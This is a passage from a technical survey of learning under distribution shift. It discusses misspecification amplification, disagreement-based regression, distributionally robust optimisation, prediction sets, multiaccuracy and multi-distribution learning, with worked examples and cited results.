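The theorem also limits how often f̂ can be badly wrong. With τ = 3ε∞, the share of training inputs where f̂ is off by 4ε∞ or more is at most of order log(|F|/δ)/(n·ε∞²), which goes to zero as n grows. ERM has no comparable guarantee. In the two-predictor example, the predictor it chooses is still off by 4.9ε∞ on 4% of inputs, however much data it gets.

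With unlimited data, ERM's risk is at most C·ε∞², so the constant 17 makes the guarantee for disagreement-based regression worse than ERM's when C is below 17. In the example, where C = 25, the new guarantee is 0.17, a modest improvement on ERM's 0.25, although the predictor the method actually chooses has a risk of only 0.01. The gap widens as C grows. With C = 1,000 and ε∞ = 0.01, ERM's risk can stay near 0.1 however much data it gets, while the bound for disagreement-based regression eventually falls to 0.0017. But with a million predictors and 99% confidence, the learner needs about 120 million examples before the bound drops to 0.01, because C still multiplies the part that depends on sample size.

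The two bounds also imply different choices of class size. A larger class usually has a smaller ε∞ but a larger estimation error for the same amount of data. In the ERM bound, C multiplies both terms equally, so the best class size doesn't depend on C. In the new bound, C multiplies only the estimation error, so the best class is simpler when the expected shift is more severe.

### Why the proof works

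The argument uses only standard tools. The expected score of f against g is what the score would be with unlimited data. Because the noise cancels, it equals the average under P of f's squared error minus g's, over the inputs where f and g differ by at least τ.

1. **No competitor beats f̄ in expectation.** Wherever some g differs from f̄ by at least τ ≥ 2ε∞, g is off by at least τ − ε∞, which is at least ε∞, while f̄ is off by at most ε∞. So the expected score of f̄ against any competitor is zero or negative, and the expected score of any candidate against f̄ is zero or positive.
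2. **Scores on the sample are close to expected scores.** With τ ≥ 3ε∞, the errors of f on the examples that survive the filter are at least 2ε∞, or at least twice those of f̄. This keeps the variance of each term in the score below 12 times the expected score. Bernstein's inequality then shows that the expected score of any f against f̄ is at most twice its score on the sample, plus a statistical error s = (80/3)·ln(|F|/δ)/n.
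3. **The output can't do much worse than f̄.** By steps 1 and 2, the highest score of f̄ on the sample is at most s/2. The method picks the predictor with the lowest such maximum, so the highest score of f̂ is also at most s/2, and in particular so is its score against f̄. Step 2 then puts the expected score of f̂ against f̄ at no more than 2·(s/2) + s = 2s.
4. **The filter catches every large error.** If f̂ is off by τ + ε∞ or more at some input, it differs from f̄ there by at least τ, so that input survives the filter. No surviving input contributes a negative amount to the expected score, by the reasoning in step 1. The large errors alone therefore contribute at most 2s, which is the bound in the theorem.

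Step 1 needs only τ ≥ 2ε∞, but the variance calculation in step 2 needs τ ≥ 3ε∞. If the learner sets τ = 2ε∞ and uses a cruder inequality in place of Bernstein's, the constant improves from 17 to 10, but the statistical part becomes C·√(log(|F|/δ)/n). Making up for the shift then takes C² times as many examples instead of C times. Amortila and colleagues don't know the best possible constant or whether the trade-off is unavoidable. For a proper learner, the constant can't be below 1, because the class might contain only one predictor, off by exactly ε∞ everywhere.

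### When ε∞ is unknown

The learner needs some idea of ε∞ to set τ, but in practice it rarely has one. A large τ is always safe, but the guarantee gets worse as τ increases. Amortila and colleagues solve this by trying a range of thresholds: 1, 1/2, 1/4 and so on, down to roughly √(log(|F|/δ)/n). With a million predictors, a million examples and 99% confidence, there are only five values to try.

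For each threshold τ, the learner keeps every predictor whose highest score is close to zero, with a small allowance for sampling error. It starts at τ = 1 and lowers τ as long as at least one predictor has been kept at every threshold so far. When the next threshold would leave none, it stops and outputs any remaining predictor.

This works because f̄ survives at every threshold of at least 3ε∞, except with the usual small failure probability. The learner therefore can't stop before it reaches the smallest such threshold, and its output has passed the test there.

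In the two-predictor example with plenty of data, the filter removes every input at 1 and 1/2, and both predictors survive. At 1/4 and 1/8, only inputs in the region count, and the bad predictor fails. At 1/16, all inputs count, so the good predictor fails by 0.0004 and neither predictor is left. The learner then goes back to 1/8 and outputs the good predictor, without being given the value of ε∞, which is 0.1.

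Choosing the threshold from a list makes the logarithm slightly larger and the constant worse. The smallest safe threshold on the list may be almost 6ε∞ instead of 3ε∞, which would raise the constant from 17 to nearly 50. A finer list would bring the constant back towards 17 and add little to the bound, since the number of thresholds enters only through the logarithm.

### Limits of the method

The theorem covers finite classes, squared loss and bounded labels. Amortila and colleagues say they restricted it to finite classes and bounded labels to keep the argument simple, and they expect that both restrictions can be relaxed. They list extending the analysis to other losses, or to other ways of measuring misspecification, among their open problems.

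Computation is a more serious obstacle. For a finite class the learner can try every pair, but a million predictors make about a trillion ordered pairs, and each pair needs a pass through the data. For a class with continuous parameters, such as neural networks of a given shape, trying every pair is impossible, and the usual alternative is to improve the parameters gradually by following the slope of the loss. The filter makes this difficult because an example counts fully when two predictions differ by τ and not at all when they differ by slightly less, so the score jumps as the parameters change. The score also isn't convex. Amortila and colleagues write that the method does not appear to be computationally tractable, and they leave finding a faster one to future work.

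It also isn't clear how much harm misspecification amplification does in practice. The lower bound for ERM is a worst case that requires the class to contain a predictor that is nearly perfect except in a small region. If the best-fitting predictors in a class have errors of similar size everywhere, ERM's error is at most a constant factor larger than that of f̄, whatever Q is. The 2024 paper contains no experiments and leaves the question of how common the problem is to empirical work. It does apply the method to reinforcement learning, where the learner's decisions change the data it receives.

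### Other ways to keep misspecification from growing

If the learner knows something about the form of the class's error, a much simpler method may remove it. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Pointwise or Pairwise*, consider learning to predict the scores that people or programs give to several answers to the same prompt. They suppose that each score is the sum of a part the class can represent and an arbitrary amount that depends only on the prompt, as when some prompts attract higher scores whatever the answer. This amount gives ordinary regression on the scores a misspecification term that more data can't remove, but it cancels if the learner instead regresses on the difference between two scores for the same prompt. Predicted differences are enough to choose the best answer to each prompt. Lee and colleagues prove that the misspecification term then disappears entirely for finite classes,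 but for linear classes taking differences can increase the variance, so ordinary regression may still be better if the misspecification is small. Their method is easy to compute, but it only helps if the class's error has this form, whereas disagreement-based regression allows any error of size up to ε∞.

Work on models that generate sequences, such as language models, gives some idea of how hard the computational problem might be. That setting has no separate test distribution, but misspecification is still multiplied, with the sequence length H in the role of C. Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, measure error by the squared Hellinger distance, a bounded measure of how much two distributions over whole sequences differ. They show that the standard training method, maximising the likelihood of each token given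 the previous ones, can have an error of order H times that of the best model in the class. Any method that minimises a sum of separate losses, one per token, has the same problem in the worst case. An estimator that compares pairs of whole models, using a min-max objective much like that of disagreement-based regression, reduces the factor to a constant but is impractical to compute.

*Square-Root Error Amplification in Proper Autoregressive Learning* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives a small example of how this happens. One parameter controls the model's output for two prompts. The correct output is random bits for the common prompt and a string of H ones for the rare prompt, which has probability 1/H. Setting the parameter to 0 is exactly right for the common prompt and has a total error of at most 2/H. But the log loss on the rare prompt adds up over all H tokens, which is enough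 to offset its rarity, so maximum likelihood sets the parameter to 1. The error on the common prompt then stays above a fixed constant however long the sequences are. Here the training method does worse on the common prompt to do better on the rare one, whereas in the two-predictor example ERM does worse on a rare region to gain a little everywhere else. In both examples, the loss that the learner minimises weights the inputs differently from the error used to judge it.

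Jiang and colleagues also determine how much of the amplification an efficient algorithm can avoid for a simple class of models with two possible tokens. Their polynomial-time method reduces the factor from order H to order √H, or to the number of parameters if that is smaller. They prove that no polynomial-time proper learner can get the factor below order √H for models with arbitrarily many parameters, under the widely believed assumption that efficient randomised algorithms can't solve every problem in NP. For sequences of 10,000 tokens, ignoring constants, the factor is about 100 for an efficient learner and 10,000 for maximum likelihood. With unlimited computing time, it would be a constant. The hardness proof relies on the structure of sequence models, so it remains open whether an efficient algorithm can avoid amplification under covariate shift.

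## Does training against the worst reweighting of the data help?

Training against the worst reweighting, called distributionally robust optimisation (DRO), can prevent misspecification amplification when the labels contain little noise. It rarely changes which classifier has the lowest error rate, and noisy labels can make it worse than ERM. In DRO, the learner minimises the largest expected loss under any permitted Q instead of the average loss under P.

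In the previous section's two-predictor example, ERM chose the bad predictor because its average loss under P was slightly lower. DRO with C = 25 compares each predictor's loss under its worst Q, which is 0.24 for the bad predictor and 0.01 for the good one, and chooses the good one. With noiseless labels and unlimited data, DRO removes the factor C from the risk bound for any class, because f̄ has risk at most ε∞² under every Q and DRO picks a predictor whose worst-case risk is no higher. The learner has to know C but nothing else about Q.

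### The worst expected loss is a tail average

DRO looks hard to carry out, since there are infinitely many permitted distributions, but the inner maximum has a simple form. Let L be the loss of a fixed predictor on a random training case and w the weight Q/P that the adversary gives the case. The weights lie between 0 and C and average 1. For any number η,

E[w·L] = η + E[w·(L − η)] ≤ η + C·E[(L − η)+],

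where all averages are under P and (L − η)+ means L − η if that is positive and 0 otherwise. The first step uses the fact that the weights average 1. The second holds because the adversary can do no better than to give weight C to every case with a loss above η and weight 0 to every case below it.

Every η therefore gives an upper bound on the adversary's result. The bound is exact if η is the level that the loss exceeds with probability 1/C, because the weights just described then average 1 and are permitted. (If many cases have a loss of exactly η, the adversary gives them whatever weight is left over.) So

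worst expected loss = min over η of { η + C·E[(L − η)+] }.

This is the average loss over the worst 1/C of cases, known in finance as the conditional value at risk (CVaR) at fraction 1/C. *Learning Models with Uniform Performance via Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Duchi and Namkoong, 2018) treats it as one of a larger family of worst-case objectives.

Take ten equally likely cases with losses 0, 0, 0, 0.1, 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.5, 0.8 and 2. The average is 0.4. With C = 5 the adversary can put all its weight on the worst two, for an expected loss of 1.4. The formula gives the same answer:

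| η | 0 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 1 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| η + 5·E[(L − η)+] | 2.0 | 1.4 | 1.4 | 1.5 | 2.0 |

Setting η = 0 gives C times the average loss, which is the standard bound from earlier. With C = 4, the worst quarter of the cases is two and a half cases, so the loss of 0.5 gets half weight and the result is 1.22.

The learner can minimise over η and the model's parameters together. If the loss is convex in the parameters, as squared loss is for linear models, the combined problem is also convex and standard software can solve it. Disagreement-based regression can't be solved this way.

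### How much data the method needs

On a sample of n examples, the objective is the average of the n/C largest training losses. If losses lie between 0 and 1, the loss exceeds the best η with probability at most 1/C, so C·(L − η)+ has variance at most C. Its sample average is therefore off by at most about √(C/n). With 100,000 examples, this bound is 0.022 when C = 50 and 0.003 when C = 1.

A simple case shows why the error can't be much smaller. If the loss is 1 with probability p near 1/C and 0 otherwise, the worst expected loss is min(1, C·p). Since p can be estimated from the sample only to within about √(1/(C·n)), the error in C·p is about √(C/n). Duchi and Namkoong build their lower bounds from losses of this kind, which are almost always zero and occasionally large.

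Their theorems replace the cap on Q/P with a softer limit, a bound on the average of a function of Q/P that grows like its k-th power, for some finite k above 1. When k is close to 1, the adversary can give enormous weights to very rare cases. The gap between the learner's worst-case loss and the lowest in the class shrinks as n^(−1/2) if k is at least 2 and as n^(−(k−1)/k) if k is smaller, up to logarithms. No method has a better worst-case rate in n. For k = 1.5 the rate is n^(−1/3), so halving the gap takes eight times as much data, compared with four times at the n^(−1/2) rate. The density ratio cap is the limit of infinite k, which is consistent with the 1/√n rate above. Duchi and Namkoong also show that, for a fixed training distribution and a sufficiently smooth problem, the model's parameters converge at the usual 1/√n rate for any k above 1.

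These guarantees don't require a well-specified class, but ERM has the better bound when the class is well-specified. Its error falls as C/n, which is 0.0005 for C = 50 and n = 100,000 examples. This comparison omits the factor for the size of the class from both bounds.

### Why classifiers gain so little

So far the adversary has reweighted whole training cases, including their labels. For a classifier, the objective is then min(1, C·error), by the earlier formula for the largest probability an event can reach. This increases with the error rate until it reaches 1, so whichever of two classifiers has fewer errors under P also has the lower worst-case error, unless both worst-case errors are 1. Hu and colleagues prove the same for the softer limits on Q/P. Choosing a model's settings by worst-case error therefore gives the same result as choosing them by ordinary error.

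This also holds under covariate shift when the input fully determines the label. ERM on the error rate is then already the robust method, so DRO gives no further benefit.

When it doesn't, the equivalence can hide a difference between models. The model in the three-group clinic from the first section errs on 2.5% of patients overall but on 40% of those with the rare disorder. Suppose a second model errs on 3% of every group. With C = 10, an adversary who reweights individual cases can raise the first model's error to 25% and the second's to 30%, so DRO selects the first. An adversary who can only change the mix of groups can raise the first model's error to 12%, while the second's stays at 3%.

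In practice, classifiers train on a smooth substitute for the error rate, such as the logistic loss, and DRO does change the result. Hu and colleagues show that any solution of the robust problem also solves an ordinary ERM problem with a steeper loss, which penalises large losses more heavily. With CVaR, for example, once η is fixed the learner is running ERM on (L − η)+, which ignores every case with a loss below η. Robust training therefore amounts to choosing another substitute for the same error rate. Hu and colleagues also prove, for a broad set of limits on Q/P, that with unlimited data and an unrestricted class the robust classifier makes the same predictions as the best classifier for P wherever the worst-case distribution puts any weight.

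They tested this with linear classifiers on eight datasets, using a limit on the Kullback–Leibler divergence, one of the softer limits. Robust training gave a higher average test error than ERM on all eight, though on some the difference was tiny. The error rose from 25.2% to 30.8% on satellite images and from 10.0% to 11.5% on handwritten digits. By their theorem, the worst-case error must have risen too. They suggest that the steeper loss made training too sensitive to outliers.

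For regression, where the learner trains and is judged on the same loss, a steeper loss can provide real protection, but DRO is still sensitive to outliers. Suppose a model must predict a single number for ten measurements, nine of them 0 and one of them 10. Under squared loss, ERM predicts 1, while DRO predicts 2 when C = 2 and 5 when C is 5 or more. The learner can't tell from the data whether the 10 is a genuine rare case or a typing error. If it is genuine, 5 is a sensible compromise, but if it is an error, ERM's prediction was already too high and DRO's is worse.

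### Label noise

Label noise causes this problem more systematically. Suppose 10% of labels are wrong at every input, at random, and C = 10. The true rule disagrees with those labels, and the adversary can build a Q from only those cases, which raises the rule's error to 100%. No classifier has an error below 10% under P, so the objective equals 1 for all of them, and minimizing it does not favor the true rule over a coin toss. If the adversary can reweight only inputs, the true rule's error stays at 10%, because the noise rate is the same at every input.

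In *Distributionally Robust Losses for Latent Covariate Mixtures*, Duchi, Hashimoto and Namkoong (2020) therefore let the adversary reweight only the inputs. The formula for the worst expected loss is the same, except that L is now the average loss at each input, so noise averages out before the adversary chooses its weights. They point out that the original version is always at least as pessimistic, and strictly more pessimistic unless the input determines the label.

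The average loss at an input is hard to estimate because each input usually occurs only once in the sample. It is fairly easy if the learner can collect several labels for each input. Duchi and colleagues rewrite the term E[(average loss at x − η)+] as the largest value of E[h(x)·(L − η)] over functions h between 0 and 1, where h(x) is the degree to which the adversary includes input x. If h can be any function, the adversary can pick out every training example whose loss exceeds η, and so again selects noise. They therefore allow only functions that vary smoothly, so that neighbouring inputs get similar weights.

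This requires the average loss to vary smoothly too, and the guarantee is weak when there are many features. With ten features, the estimation error in a typical version of Duchi and colleagues' bound falls as n^(−1/11), so halving it takes about 2,000 times as much data. They think the bound is too pessimistic, since their method did well in tests with many features.

Reweighting only the inputs doesn't solve the problem if some regions are noisier than others. Suppose C = 2 and the labels have noise of variance 1 on half of the inputs and no noise on the other half. One predictor is exactly right in the noisy half and has a squared error of 0.9 in the noiseless half. A second has a squared error of 0.01 everywhere.

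| Predictor | Loss, noisy half | Loss, noiseless half | Worst expected loss | Worst regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uneven | 1.00 | 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.89 |
| Even | 1.01 | 0.01 | 1.01 | 0.01 |

DRO selects the uneven predictor because its loss in the noisy half is 0.01 lower. Both predictors have their highest loss in that half, but almost all of it comes from noise that no predictor could remove. ERM would have selected the even predictor.

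*Minimax Regret Optimization for Robust Machine Learning under Distribution Shift* (Agarwal and Zhang, 2022) proposes the remedy in the last column, which is to minimise the worst regret. The regret of a predictor under Q is its expected loss minus the lowest expected loss of any predictor in the class under the same Q. Noise adds equally to both losses and cancels, so this method selects the even predictor. With unlimited data it also prevents misspecification amplification. The regret of f̄ is at most ε∞² under every Q, and the chosen predictor's worst regret is no larger than that of f̄. The best predictor for Q has risk at most ε∞², so the chosen predictor's risk is at most 2ε∞².

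On a finite sample, regret has the same weakness as the input-only version of DRO, because an adversary who can weight each training input separately will choose the examples whose noise happens to make the predictor look inaccurate. The learner therefore has to restrict the weights. Disagreement-based regression does this by letting the weights depend only on how far two predictions differ.

### When the class is right, nothing needs reweighting

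Wen, Yu and Greiner (2014), in *Robust Learning under Uncertain Test Distributions*, ask when an adversary can change which model is best by reweighting the inputs. If one model has the lowest expected loss at every input, it also has the lowest expected loss under every reweighting. In a well-specified regression class, the true function is such a model.

If some model is best under every permitted weighting of the data, empirical risk minimisation (ERM) with unlimited data finds one that is equally good. ERM minimises expected loss when all weights are 1, so its model ties with the best model at that weighting. The expected loss of ERM's model minus that of the best model is a linear function of the weights, and it is never negative on the permitted set. The weighting with all weights equal to 1 lies in the interior of that set, and a linear function that is zero at an interior point and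 never negative must be zero throughout. The two models therefore tie under every permitted weighting, and robust training can't improve on ERM.

A similar result can hold when the adversary also reweights labels. Duchi and Namkoong show that in a well-specified linear regression, with noise that is symmetric and has a single peak, the true parameters minimise both the robust and ordinary objectives. They add that the robust estimator may need more data than least squares to find these parameters. With finite data, the choice of method can still matter, as the earlier comparison of ridge regression and ERM showed.

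Reweighting isn't always necessary for an imperfect class either. Wen and colleagues describe a gentle curve that some straight line fits to within ε everywhere, and conclude that reweighting will not help much there. That holds if the learner picks such a line, but ERM may pick another model, as in the two-predictor example.

This result leads to a practical test. The learner trains one model by ERM and another against the adversary, then compares their worst-case losses. If the losses differ, no single model is best under every weighting, and reweighting might help. If they are equal, a best model probably exists, although contrived exceptions are possible.

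Wen and colleagues first tried the test on 500 artificial points, fitting straight lines to data from a line and from a cubic curve. The adversary's weights were sums of smooth bumps. The two losses were nearly equal for the linear data but differed noticeably for the cubic data, even when the bumps were fairly wide. On ten real datasets, linear models failed the test on only two, one about liver disorders and one about cars' fuel consumption. The difference was no longer significant with a more flexible class of models.

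Wen and colleagues then gave the learner unlabelled test inputs, so that it could weight the training data to match. This lowered the test loss on the two datasets that had failed. On the datasets where the linear model fitted well, it made no significant improvement and sometimes raised the loss. The number of datasets that fail depends on the strength of the adversary. Wen and colleagues chose a medium-strength adversary, and they note that a strong enough one would make every dataset fail, because no model is exactly right on real data.

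### Experiments on rare groups

Experiments from 2018 to 2021, with models much smaller than today's, gave mixed results. Duchi and Namkoong trained digit classifiers on handwritten images, with up to 10% replaced by typewritten ones, and measured the error on typewritten digits. They used the k = 2 limit rather than CVaR.

| Typewritten share of training data | ERM error | Robust error |
|---|---|---|
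| 0% | 17.35% | 16.78% |
| 1% | 6.01% | 5.18% |
| 10% | 2.10% | 0.61% |

The error on handwritten digits rose by at most 0.2 percentage points. The gain was small when the training data contained no typewritten digits, as expected, since the method can only reweight examples in the sample.

CVaR did less well on four datasets where a misleading cue usually predicts the label. In one of them, Waterbirds, most photographs of waterbirds have water in the background, and classifiers tend to fail on waterbirds photographed on land. *Just Train Twice* (Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues, 2021) compared accuracy on the worst group in each dataset. The paper's own method trains a model by ERM, finds the training examples that model gets wrong, and trains a second model with a fixed extra weight on those examples.

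| Dataset and task | ERM | CVaR | Just Train Twice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds (type of bird) | 72.6% | 75.9% | 86.7% |
| CelebA (hair colour) | 47.2% | 64.4% | 81.1% |
| MultiNLI (whether one sentence follows from another) | 67.9% | 68.0% | 72.6% |
| CivilComments (toxic comments) | 57.4% | 60.5% | 69.3% |

CVaR's large gain on CelebA came with a fall in average accuracy from 95.6% to 82.5%. It also relied on validation data with group labels, which the learner in this setting wouldn't have. Liu and colleagues used that data to choose the settings of every method, including the CVaR fraction. When they chose the settings by average accuracy instead, CVaR's worst-group accuracy fell to 62.0% on Waterbirds and 36.1% on CelebA, and their own method's fell to 62.5% and 40.6%.

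The chosen fractions may explain part of the pattern. The worst group made up about 1% of the training data in each dataset, so a guarantee that covers it needs C to be about 100. The best CVaR fraction was 0.85% on CelebA (C = 117), but 20% on Waterbirds (C = 5) and 50% on MultiNLI (C = 2), and a guarantee at those last two values is weak for a group that small. Liu and colleagues focus more on how the set of examples that CVaR emphasises keeps changing during training. On Waterbirds, the worst group's share of that set varied between 1% and 10%. Their own method also got worse on Waterbirds when they recomputed its set of mistakes every 10 or 20 passes through the data.

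Another problem is that large neural networks can fit every training example. *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks* (2020) points out that a model with almost no average training loss also has almost no worst-case training loss, so the robust objective can't improve it. Such models still fail on rare groups, but only on new examples. Consistent with this, Liu and colleagues found that reweighting methods needed early stopping or strong penalties on large parameters.

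### Prediction sets

A learner can also keep its model and give less specific answers. *Robust Validation* (Cauchois, Gupta and colleagues, 2020) does this with prediction sets, which list all the labels that seem plausible for an input. The model gives each possible label a score that is high when the label looks implausible, such as its distance from the predicted value. The set contains every label that scores at most t, a threshold the learner chooses using held-out labelled examples from P.

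Without shift, the learner can keep the set from missing the true label more than a fraction α of the time by choosing t so that a fraction α of the held-out scores exceed it. A permitted Q can make misses at most C times as common, so lowering that fraction to α/C keeps the miss rate at or below α on every permitted Q. Cauchois and colleagues prove a general version for the softer limits on Q/P, where the right threshold is always an ordinary quantile of the scores at an adjusted level.

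With n held-out examples, t is the score whose rank from the bottom is (n + 1)(1 − α/C), rounded up. Averaged over the draw of the held-out sample, the miss rate is then at most α/C under P and so at most α under Q, even if the adversary sees the sets before choosing Q. n must be at least C/α − 1, or the rank would exceed n. For α = 5%, this requires at least 199 held-out examples when C = 10 and 999 when C = 50.

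The sets grow more when the model makes large errors more often. If the errors are normally distributed, a 95% interval extends 1.96 standard deviations each way. Protecting it against C = 10 extends this to 2.81, and against C = 50 to 3.29. If the chance of an error larger than t falls only as 1/t², the width grows as √C, so the interval is about 3.2 times as wide for C = 10 and 7.1 times as wide for C = 50.

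Label noise makes the rule's answers less informative here too, because the threshold protects against an adversary who can reweight labels. Suppose again that 10% of yes-or-no labels are wrong at every input, and that the learner can accept a miss rate of 10%. Always giving only the more likely label achieves this under any covariate shift. With C = 10, the rule aims for a miss rate of 1% instead, so it must give both labels, "yes or no", on at least 90% of inputs.

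The learner still has to choose C. Cauchois and colleagues suggest searching the held-out data for regions of a chosen minimum size where the sets miss most often, then allowing for enough shift to cover them. This assumes that future shifts will resemble variation already present in the data. Other researchers built new test sets for two standard image benchmarks, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, by following the original procedures, and the results give some idea of realistic values of C. Cauchois and colleagues report that error rates on the new images were 1.5 to 2 times as high, so C was at least that large even though the researchers were trying to avoid any shift.

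## Does it help to know what kinds of shift are possible?

A learner that knows which shifts are possible only has to guard against those. If it knows a set of weight functions that includes the adversary's choice, it can predict the average outcome correctly on every resulting Q. If it can sample from several populations and Q is a mixture of them, it may need far fewer examples than the factor C implies, though noisy labels can remove this advantage. If Q can be anything, the learner can still use data from several populations to rule out some predictors, but the information in those populations limits the guarantee.

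### Correct averages under a known class of shifts

Suppose a clinic's model gives each patient a probability f(x) of being ill, and the label y is 1 for ill patients and 0 for the rest. The learner has a class W of weight functions, each describing one way in which the mix of patients might change. The model is multiaccurate for W, within α, if

|E[w(x)·(y − f(x))]| ≤ α for every w in W,

where the average is under P. Multicalibration is a stronger property, in which the weights may also depend on the prediction f(x). It requires, for example, that about 30% of the rare-disorder patients to whom the model gives a 30% chance are in fact ill.

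Multiaccuracy is useful because multiplying by Q/P turns an average under P into an average under Q. If w = Q/P is in W, the expression above is the average outcome under Q minus the average prediction under Q, so the two averages differ by at most α. This holds for every Q whose ratio is in W, so an adaptive adversary choosing among these Q can't push the difference above α. If Q/P isn't in W, the difference can exceed α by at most the average distance under P between Q/P and the nearest weight function in W.

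In the three-group clinic from the first section, 18% of patients have a chronic condition and 2% have a rare disorder. Let W contain one function per group, equal to 1 inside the group and 0 outside, and let α be 0.001. The average prediction can be off by up to 5 percentage points (0.001/0.02) in the rare group and about 0.6 points in the chronic group. Under the worst mix for C = 10, which is 20% rare and 80% chronic cases, the average prediction is off by at most 1.4 points.

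The amount of data needed still depends on C, because with weights up to C, the sampling error in each average is about √(C/n), as in DRO.

### Finding and correcting the errors

A simple loop makes any starting model multiaccurate. Deng, Dwork and Zhang (2023), in *HappyMap*, analyse a general version, which for squared loss works as follows:

1. Search W for a function w for which the average of w(x)·(f(x) − y) is above α or below −α.
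2. If there is none, stop.
3. Otherwise, subtract a small multiple of w(x) from every prediction if the average was positive, or add it if the average was negative. Clip the results to between 0 and 1 and return to step 1.

With a suitable step size, each correction lowers the model's squared loss by at least α²/B, where B is the largest average of w² over the class. The loss starts at 1 or less and can't go below 0, so the loop ends after at most B/α² corrections. For density ratios capped at C, B is at most C. The search in step 1 can be the hard part. Deng and colleagues note that it is at least as hard as finding a nearly optimal classifier without any assumption about the labels. In practice, the learner fits a ridge regression or a decision tree to the model's current errors.

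This loop can also undo misspecification amplification if W contains the right function. In the earlier two-predictor example, ERM chose a predictor that was off by 0.49 in a region containing 4% of training inputs. Suppose W contains the function that is 25 inside the region and 0 elsewhere. The average in step 1 is 25 × 0.04 × 0.49 = 0.49, and the corrections change predictions only inside the region. With α = 0.01, they reduce the error there to 0.01 or less, and the risk under the worst Q falls from 0.24 to at most 0.0001. The corrected predictor is no longer in the original class.

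### Universal adaptability

The usual way to estimate an average in a new population is propensity scoring, a form of importance weighting. It needs unlabelled inputs from Q and a new estimate of Q/P for each population. *Universal adaptability* (Kim, Kern and colleagues, 2022) studies when one predictor, trained without any data from Q, can do about as well. A predictor is universally adaptable if, for every Q, its average prediction is at most slightly less accurate than the estimate from the best propensity model in a chosen family. The paper proves that it is enough for the predictor to be multiaccurate to within α for the weights that the family can produce. The extra error is then at most α plus the average error in the best model's weights. The analyst needs unlabelled inputs from Q only to average the trained predictor's outputs over them.

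Kim and colleagues tested this on two US health surveys linked to death records. They trained on 20,050 people from one survey and estimated 15-year mortality among 19,738 people in the other, both overall and in subgroups by sex, age and ethnicity. The surveys sampled these groups at different rates, and mortality was 27.7% in the first and 17.6% in the second. The table gives the size of each method's error in percentage points. The middle column averages the published errors over the 12 subgroups.

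| Method | Whole population | Average over subgroups | Ages 18 to 24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training survey's own average | 10.1 | 6.5 | 1.6 |
| Propensity weights | 2.4 | 2.0 | 0.0 |
| Propensity weights fitted to each subgroup | – | 1.7 | 0.4 |
| Random forest trained with propensity weights | 0.4 | 2.1 | 5.2 |
| Random forest | 1.1 | 2.1 | 6.0 |
| Random forest corrected with ridge regression | 0.5 | 1.1 | 1.8 |

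The corrected forest had the lowest average error over subgroups, even though it hadn't seen the test inputs and the propensity-weighted methods had. It wasn't the best in every subgroup. In the youngest group, only 2.2% died, so an error of 1.8 percentage points is large.

A second experiment used voting surveys with increasingly extreme shifts. Correction with ridge regression stayed competitive with propensity weights, which were almost unbiased but varied a lot from sample to sample. Correction with decision trees worked well when a tree had generated the shift and poorly when a logistic model had. So the method depends on W containing something close to the real shift.

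*Multicalibration Boosting* (Ye and Li, 2026) makes this dependence more precise. Any non-negative function h in the class describes a shift to a distribution Q, where each input x is h(x)/E[h] times as common, and the error on Q is below α/E[h]. If h is at most 1, this density ratio is at most 1/E[h], so the error bound is α times an upper bound on the density ratio. The same error bound applies to how often a predicted quantile is too low, so the method can also produce prediction intervals that keep roughly the right coverage under known shifts.

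Ye and Li also show that the correction loop can protect against more shifts than the learner explicitly searches for. If each step fits a small decision tree, the final model is approximately unbiased for weights that are sums of many such trees, though the bound loosens as the weights get larger. In their simulations with curved subgroups and smoothly varying weights, trees reduced bias and squared error much more than constant or linear corrections did. They suggest trees as a safer default when little is known about the shift. But trees barely helped when the data lacked the features that distinguished the groups.

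### A correct average can hide inaccurate predictions

Suppose half the patients in every group at the clinic are ill, and a blood marker shows exactly which half. A model that ignores the marker and gives everyone a 50% chance of illness has the right average under every mix of groups, but it is useless for deciding whom to treat. Gopalan and Hu (2025) make the same point about ordinary calibration in *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability*, since a model that always predicts the overall average is perfectly calibrated.

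Adding weight functions that depend on the marker would reveal this model's errors. The larger W is, the closer multiaccuracy comes to accuracy, and if W contains every function between 0 and C, the model's average distance from the true function under P can be at most 2α/C. The learner then has to learn the true function, so knowing the class of shifts no longer helps. Multicalibration does better than multiaccuracy here. Gopalan and Hu report that multicalibration for a rich class also makes a model competitive with the best predictor in that class, for many losses at once.

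Correcting for bias can mean giving up some accuracy. In Ye and Li's simulations, the corrected models had lower squared error than the models they started from, but ordinary boosting, which is designed only to reduce squared error, had slightly lower error than the corrected models.

### Several training populations

Suppose the learner can draw labelled examples from k populations, such as the patients of k hospitals, and the test distribution Q is a mixture of them. The risk under a mixture is a weighted average of the risks on its parts, so it can't exceed the risk on the worst population. A predictor that does well on all k populations therefore does well on every mixture, including one chosen by an adaptive adversary. This doesn't require covariate shift, because the learner gets labels from every population. Finding such a predictor is called multi-distribution learning.

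The general theory already gives a bound. If the learner pools equal amounts of data from all k populations, no mixture can make anything more than k times as common as in the pool, so C = k. For a well-specified class with VC dimension d and no label noise, about k·d/ε examples are then enough for an error of ε. But the learner can do much better by choosing where to sample. Hanashiro, Shetty and Jaillet (2026), in *Is Multi-Distribution Learning as Easy as PAC Learning*, describe a procedure based on earlier work:

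1. Train a predictor on an equal mixture of the populations that still need one, until its average error over them is at most ε/2.
2. At most half of these populations can then have an error above ε. Test the predictor on a small sample from each to find out which.
3. Set aside the populations that pass, and repeat with the rest.

With 50 populations, this takes about six rounds. Each round needs about d/ε examples for training and k/ε for testing, so the total is about (d + k)/ε, ignoring logarithms. This version gives different populations different predictors, but other methods find one predictor for all of them from about as many examples.

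If no predictor in the class is perfect, the usual goal is a worst-population risk within ε of the lowest that any of them achieves. Zhang, Zhan and colleagues (2023) prove in *Optimal Multi-Distribution Learning* that about (d + k)/ε² examples are enough, which matches the known lower bound up to logarithmic factors. Peng (2023) independently reached nearly the same result in *The sample complexity of multi-distribution learning*. As *Sample-Adaptivity Tradeoff in On-Demand Sampling* (2025) explains, most methods for this problem simulate a game in which one player picks predictors and the other picks mixtures of the populations. The second player puts more weight on populations where the current predictors do badly, and the learner samples more from those.

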